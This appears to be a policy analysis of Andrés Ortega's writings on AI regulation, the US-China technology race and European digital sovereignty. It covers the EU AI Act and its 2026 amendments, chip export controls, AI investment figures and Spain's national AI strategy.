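The EU's AI Act is the best test of these ideas, because it turns many of the 2019 principles into law. It also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission presents the law as a way for Europe "to play a leading role globally", which is also how Ortega sees regulation.

The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and puts strict duties on high-risk uses such as software that sifts job applications. Most other uses carry few duties or none. Software that reads inattention from pupils' faces, which Lee presented as acceptable in China, comes close to the banned use of emotion recognition in schools. In this case, the same principles have led to different rules, as Ortega predicted.

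Ortega was less successful in predicting the form of the European rules. He wrote that the United States had "more of a risk approach", the EU one of privacy and precaution, and China one of state surveillance. If he meant that Americans regulate according to the degree of risk, the Commission contradicted him in 2021 by proposing a law that did the same. The Spanish phrase could also mean that Americans are readier to take risks, which fits the contrast with precaution better. Even then, the division is too simple, because the AI Act combines outright bans, which are precautionary, with freedom for the many uses that legislators considered harmless.

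Applying the law has been slow because its high-risk rules depend heavily on official technical standards, which have been late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management.

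The EU therefore amended the law in July 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment left in place the duties that already applied, including those on general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. The amendment also added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

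Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Supporters of strict rules could instead conclude that the delay leaves people without protection for longer.

The delay supports Ortega's view that application is the hard part, but it lends less support to his view that the fight would be between powers. Much of the trouble arose inside Europe, among legislators, standards committees and companies worried about costs, which is closer to what Mittelstadt expected. Legislators also said the changes would defend European competitiveness. This partly supports Ortega's warning about regulating without digital power, since a bloc confident of its own AI industry would have had less reason to hesitate.

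### A split, and who fills the gap

The transatlantic split Ortega feared has come about. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist" instead of "robust". If Trump said "globalist", he could still accept national rules. With either wording, the shared foundations Ortega wanted are unlikely under this president.

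Trump's government still uses regulation as an instrument of power. Days before the speech, his Commerce Department had issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, among them Singapore and Brazil, to obtain American licences for certain dealings in advanced chips, with the aim of keeping that computing power from China. Although Washington rejects rules on how companies may use AI, it restricts who may have it, and these restrictions bind foreigners as firmly as the GDPR does.

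China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. European law also requires assessments and documentation, but not a test of political loyalty, so Chinese and European practice differ as much as Ortega thought, despite their shared vocabulary.

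It is much less clear that other countries are adopting the Chinese model. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control and for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also promised 20 million dollars to support cooperation among the region's economies (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). This is a small bid for influence, and governments can accept the money without copying China's rules. South Korea, one of China's neighbours, has partly followed the European model. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does for high-risk ones, but does not copy the EU's list of bans.

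## The US-China technology race and Europe's place in it

Ortega wrote his study of the technology race as a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which published it in two parts in January and April 2020. The Spanish edition, *La carrera entre EEUU y China y el futuro de las relaciones transatlánticas* (Ortega, 2020), combines both parts. Ortega concludes that Europe should cut some of its technological ties with China, though fewer than Washington wanted, and agree on a common policy with the United States.

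Ortega argues that technological superiority is an essential condition of power, including military power. When China reached the front rank in AI and biotechnology, which the United States had dominated, American policy turned to slowing China down. Ortega adds that even the United States is too small to meet the challenge alone and needs allies, above all in Europe. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because a US government that saw no need for allies would have little reason to adopt his agenda.

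His evidence comes from think-tank studies, press reports and interviews. The interviewees he names all worked for American institutions, and the study has better information about Washington's aims than about Beijing's.

### Surveillance and the control of data

Ortega also argues that technology carries the values of the society that makes it. His main example is surveillance. At least 75 of the 176 countries in a 2019 survey used AI for surveillance. He counts 64 states with Chinese systems, some of which Western companies had helped develop. He fears that China is exporting techno-authoritarianism along with the equipment.

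The numbers show who has the equipment but not how the police use it. Ortega notes that London had almost as many cameras as Beijing, and more per inhabitant. If democracies and dictatorships can use the same camera, the buyer's laws may matter more than the maker's values. He thinks the main difference is that companies operating in China must hand over data when the government asks, while American and European companies need not. But under the Cloud Act, American authorities can also compel companies to hand over data. A better distinction would be whether courts can refuse the government's request.

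Ortega identifies three models of data control, a contrast he later repeated in the Edgeryders interview. American companies such as Google and Amazon make money from the data they collect. The EU puts the rights of citizens and consumers first, which may make it less competitive. The Chinese state sponsors the technology and can obtain whatever data it wants. He expects the contest between these models to shape the world economy and geopolitics.

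The scheme is useful, but it defines the American and Chinese models by who holds the data and the European one by what rights people have over it. Europeans can therefore have strong rights over data that American companies hold, which is roughly their situation.

Ortega also thought that China's large population and intrusive state gave it more data, and therefore an advantage in training AI. Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher agree in *Las otras geopolíticas de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), an article from the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, that data are vital, but they think the advantage is probably limited to specific applications. For example, millions of photographs of faces help to train facial recognition but do little for a program that writes software.

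### Networks, chips and web services

Europe's dependence differs across the three technologies Ortega examines. In 5G mobile networks, Europe had two capable manufacturers, Nokia and Ericsson, while the United States had none that could compete with Huawei. But European operators had already bought Huawei equipment for their 4G networks, and replacing it would be expensive. Washington warned that China could use the equipment to control or interrupt traffic, and threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Britain if it went ahead with Huawei. British technicians had found no hidden point of entry, but a supplier can add one later in a software update.

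Ortega thought Europe had lost the first wave of AI and should aim for later ones. China was close behind the United States but depended on foreign chips. Only 16% of the chips used in China were made there, and half of those were made by Chinese firms. He cited experts who put American chip production two or three generations ahead of China's, a gap that would take at least ten years to close.

The phrase "American production" is misleading. As Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher point out, American companies dominate chip design and intellectual property, but both powers rely on South Korea, Japan and above all Taiwan for manufacturing. The United States could therefore block China only with its allies' help. This dependence supports Ortega's point about allies better than his own account does, although the most important allies were in Asia.

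A few American companies dominated web services, including cloud computing (the rental of computing power and storage over the internet). Ortega feared that Europeans would end up choosing between American and Chinese providers. He thought they could choose either on economic grounds, but not on political grounds, because Chinese values were too different.

### Shares that exceed 100%

Ortega's figures for AI investment contain a mistake. He gives the United States two-thirds of the world's equity investment in AI "today", up from 3% in 2015, and gives China 36% and the EU 8% for 2017. These shares add up to about 110%. The same shares appear in the English original, CSIS's *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations*, so the mistake was not introduced in translation.

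The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) gives 3% as China's share in 2015, not America's, and the American two-thirds as a share of all investment since 2011.

| | Ortega | OECD, 2017 | OECD, 2011 to mid-2018 | OECD, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | two-thirds | at most 56% | two-thirds | 57% |
| China | 36% | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| EU | 8% | 8% | 5% to 6% | 4% |

The American figure for 2017 is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and the EU's longer-term share is also a remainder. The 2020 column comes from OECD (2021), which used a different database and counted the United Kingdom separately.

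With the correction, it was China that rose sharply, whereas Ortega has the United States rising from almost nothing to dominance. Even China's rise was fragile, since the news app Toutiao alone raised 3 billion dollars in 2017, about half of what all Chinese AI start-ups attracted that year. The EU's 8% was also weaker than it looked, because British firms had received 55% of the bloc's AI investment since 2011. That figure would have supported Ortega's warning that Brexit would weaken the EU in this field.

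His estimates for 2016 are sounder. They put AI investment at 15 to 23 billion dollars in the United States, 8 to 12 billion in Asia and 3 to 4 billion in Europe, including the United Kingdom. "Asia" here means China, Japan and South Korea, so the figures don't compare the United States and China directly. The three ranges add up to the world total that the OECD reports for that year. Companies' internal spending made up about 70% of that total, and large technology firms made three-quarters of all the investment. Europe's figure is therefore low largely because it lacks such firms, and a public research budget would not change that quickly.

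The ranking also depends on the measure. According to figures cited by Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher, China had 61% of the world's AI patents and the United States 21%, but the United States produced more of the most influential models.

### Selective decoupling and a common agenda

Ortega thought some decoupling was inevitable for Europe but wanted much less of it than the United States did. Europe traded too much with China to leave its technological system altogether. He also warned that if Washington cut China off, it could provoke "an increased national technological push by China", in the words of the CSIS version, which the policy was meant to prevent.

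Ortega never says how to decide which ties to cut. His treatment of 5G suggests one possible test, which is whether a hostile supplier could shut down something essential. By that test, Europe would keep Huawei out of the core of its networks but could go on buying Chinese phones. Other cases are harder to judge. When the Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016, no network was at risk, but Europe lost control of valuable knowledge.

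The Spanish edition ends with 13 proposals for the United States and Europe. The main ones are:

- a serious debate on the values built into new technology and its effects on human rights;
- compatible rules, especially for AI systems still at the design stage;
- a joint technical study of the risks of relying on Chinese telecoms equipment;
- screening of Chinese investment in strategic companies and infrastructure, with shared intelligence;
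- much more European investment in technology, with American support, and public purchasing that favours early innovation;
- trade talks that aim to limit Chinese state aid and no longer try to dismantle state companies;
- export controls based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing 42-country agreement on arms and dual-use technology, without a return to Cold War bans.

Most of these proposals are for talks or shared analysis, so they are easy to accept but hard to judge. The proposal on state companies is the most realistic. Ortega reasons that Beijing will not give these companies up, because they are part of the Communist Party's system of control, but that it might bargain over subsidies.

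In the section on AI, Ortega complains that the EU has failed to take account of the effects on work and rising inequality, at least during the transition. He offers no evidence for this, and none of his 13 proposals deals with it. But as Ortega had reported in 2019, preparing for social and economic change was one of the three pillars of the European Commission's AI policy. He may have meant that little had come of it, which is a fair but different criticism. He was still concerned about these effects in 2023, when his column on AI discussed jobs and who would pay for the welfare state and did not cover the race between powers.

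### A plan for Spain

Ortega had already worked out what a medium-sized country might do. In June 2019, when Spain was preparing a national AI strategy, he and an Elcano colleague, Félix Arteaga, published their own proposal. *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial* (Arteaga and Ortega, 2019) argues that Spain had good researchers but nobody to coordinate them, and that a strategy written only by civil servants would not be truly national.

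They wanted to connect four groups: decision-makers such as governments, AI developers such as companies and public services, holders of knowledge such as universities, and supporters such as investors and think tanks. The work would start with a reliable map of Spain's capabilities, because existing lists mixed real ones with imaginary ones. Companies would then pay for a research hub with salaries high enough to keep top scientists in the country. Public money would also help fund the hub, to direct some of its work towards services such as health, and smaller firms could join later.

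The two authors proposed that a high commissioner or similar figure lead the network, with backing from the prime minister's office. They also suggested a ministry for digital affairs. Although they describe the network as agile and free of hierarchy, they placed a large structure below the commissioner, including a council, a management board, an agency and a public forum.

They proposed that public and private investment in Spain should reach about 200 million euros a year within three to five years, because France, with twice Spain's GDP, had promised 1.5 billion over five years. But they also cited the Commission's target of 20 billion a year for the whole EU, public and private. Spain's 200 million would have been 1% of that, far below its share of the European economy.

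Spain adopted a national strategy in December 2020, with 600 million euros of public money for 2021 to 2023. That is 200 million a year before any private investment, so the government went further than the proposal. It had also created a state secretariat for digitalisation and AI, and a ministry for digital transformation followed in 2023. The Commission had asked every member state for a strategy and other countries were setting up similar bodies, so the resemblance does not prove that the proposal influenced the government. Spain also started from a government plan and public funds, whereas Arteaga and Ortega had wanted companies to finance the first step.

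### Digital sovereignty from Madrid

A year later, Ortega returned to Spain's position in an essay for Telefónica's *La soberanía digital de Europa* (2020), a collection produced with the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He calls digital sovereignty a "diffuse" concept and takes it to mean that Europeans control their digital environment while depending heavily on others. Spain was too small to compete alone. It spent 1.24% of GDP on research and development in 2018, less than in 2010 and well below the EU average of about 2%.

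Spain therefore had reason to favour European projects, so long as they were not just Franco-German ones. France and Germany were setting up a joint AI centre and a European cloud project called GAIA-X. Ortega argued that the "European champions" such policies were meant to create had to come from other countries too. This is a reasonable demand from Madrid, but champions need scale, which is harder to achieve when money and factories are spread among many countries.

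Ortega insists that sovereignty needs resources, and compares 20 billion euros a year for European AI with the larger research budget of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He presents the 20 billion as the Commission's own annual budget, but it was the target for everyone's spending combined, as he and Arteaga had correctly explained the year before. The Commission had proposed to contribute 7 billion over seven years, or one billion a year, so the gap between its contribution and Alphabet's budget was far larger than he suggested.

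Ortega also set a measurable target. None of the world's ten largest technology companies was European, and he wanted at least two on the list before the Commission's term ended in November 2024. Europe missed the target, which was unrealistic from the start because companies rarely grow that much in four years. Ortega offered no plan for reaching it.

Ortega's essay treats the operators' position on 5G more sympathetically than the CSIS study does. The number of main equipment suppliers had fallen from 15 to three in a decade, and the European ones cost more than Huawei. Ortega reports a perception in Spain that Washington opposed Huawei partly to give American firms time to catch up. He sees a conflict between sovereignty and competition, because excluding the cheapest supplier leaves buyers with only two. Telefónica, which published the collection, had invested in Huawei equipment and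 stood to lose from a ban. Ortega mentions the company's exposure in Latin America, which is relevant to weighing his account of Spanish opinion.

### Countries outside the race

Colomina Saló and Galceran-Vercher object to describing AI as a race between the United States, China and, some way behind, the EU, because this treats poorer countries as places where the great powers compete and hides what those countries do themselves. They prefer to speak of "geopolitics" in the plural. A fuller account of AI talent, for instance, would include the workers, mostly in the Global South, who label the data that programs learn from.

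The criticism fits Ortega's study. He complains that Europe has become a battlefield between two powers, which is "the opposite" of sovereignty, yet he gives Africa and the Middle East a similar role. He treats the 64 states with Chinese surveillance systems as recipients of Chinese influence, though their governments chose to buy the systems. Their reasons matter for his own purposes. If they bought because the systems were cheap or came with a loan, a transatlantic declaration on values will not win them over.

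He does better with Latin America in the Telefónica essay, where he describes a "technological triangle" that could benefit Spain, China and the region. But he does not develop the idea or say what Latin American governments want from it. He had also written about poor countries and automation for the G20.

### Chips, models and clouds since 2020

Ortega's warning that restrictions would push China to develop its own technology has held up. Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines in October 2022. In August 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a processor made in China at a level of miniaturisation that Taiwan's TSMC had reached in 2018. The estimate that the gap would take ten years to close, which runs until about 2029, could still prove right. This one processor was five years behind TSMC, and making such chips cheaply and in large numbers is harder than making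 them at all.

Chinese AI models have caught up with American ones faster than Chinese chips have. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with leading American systems on reasoning tasks, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind since. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, in a version designed to comply with earlier export limits. Ortega had tied leadership in AI closely to advanced chips, but the link is looser than he thought, because good engineering can make up for part of the shortage. The US government evidently still thinks the link matters, since it continues to restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China.

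Ortega said Britain would be a decisive case on 5G. Six days after the date on the Spanish edition, the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The EU moved more slowly and left the decision to each country until January 2026, when the Commission proposed binding rules against high-risk suppliers. Spain has wavered, and in August 2025 its government cited strategic autonomy when it cancelled a contract for Telefónica to supply Huawei equipment for the national research network.

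Europe's dependence on American clouds has not eased. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that European providers had 15% of their home market, down from 29% in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70%. Europe has built more computing power of its own, but with foreign parts. JUPITER, the supercomputer that Germany inaugurated in September 2025, runs on some 24,000 Nvidia chips. Owning JUPITER lets Europeans decide who uses it, but does not guarantee that they can buy another machine like it.

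### An unwilling partner

The premise that the United States needs Europe has held up worst. Ortega knew the relationship was strained. Donald Trump, then in his first term, had called the EU a "foe" and imposed tariffs on it. Ortega still expected common interests to prevail, and advised Washington to support European strategic autonomy as a form of shared responsibility.

Part of Ortega's agenda came about, but under pressure. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU accepted American tariffs of 15% on most of its exports, said it intended to buy at least 40 billion dollars' worth of American AI chips, and agreed to work towards American security standards to keep technology from reaching "destinations of concern". Ortega had wanted coordination on this last point, but he had imagined an agreement between partners who needed each other, whereas the EU was trying to limit the damage from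 a trade dispute.

Days later, Trump threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States because of his role in regulating online platforms. Ortega quotes Breton's call for "technological sovereignty". Meanwhile, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, even though he was threatening to withhold chips from allies.

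None of this makes China a safer supplier, and Ortega's reasons for keeping it out of critical networks still apply. But his agenda has no proposal for reducing Europe's dependence on the United States, which he had described as possibly "neocolonial". He even counts on American support for the investment that would make Europe more independent.
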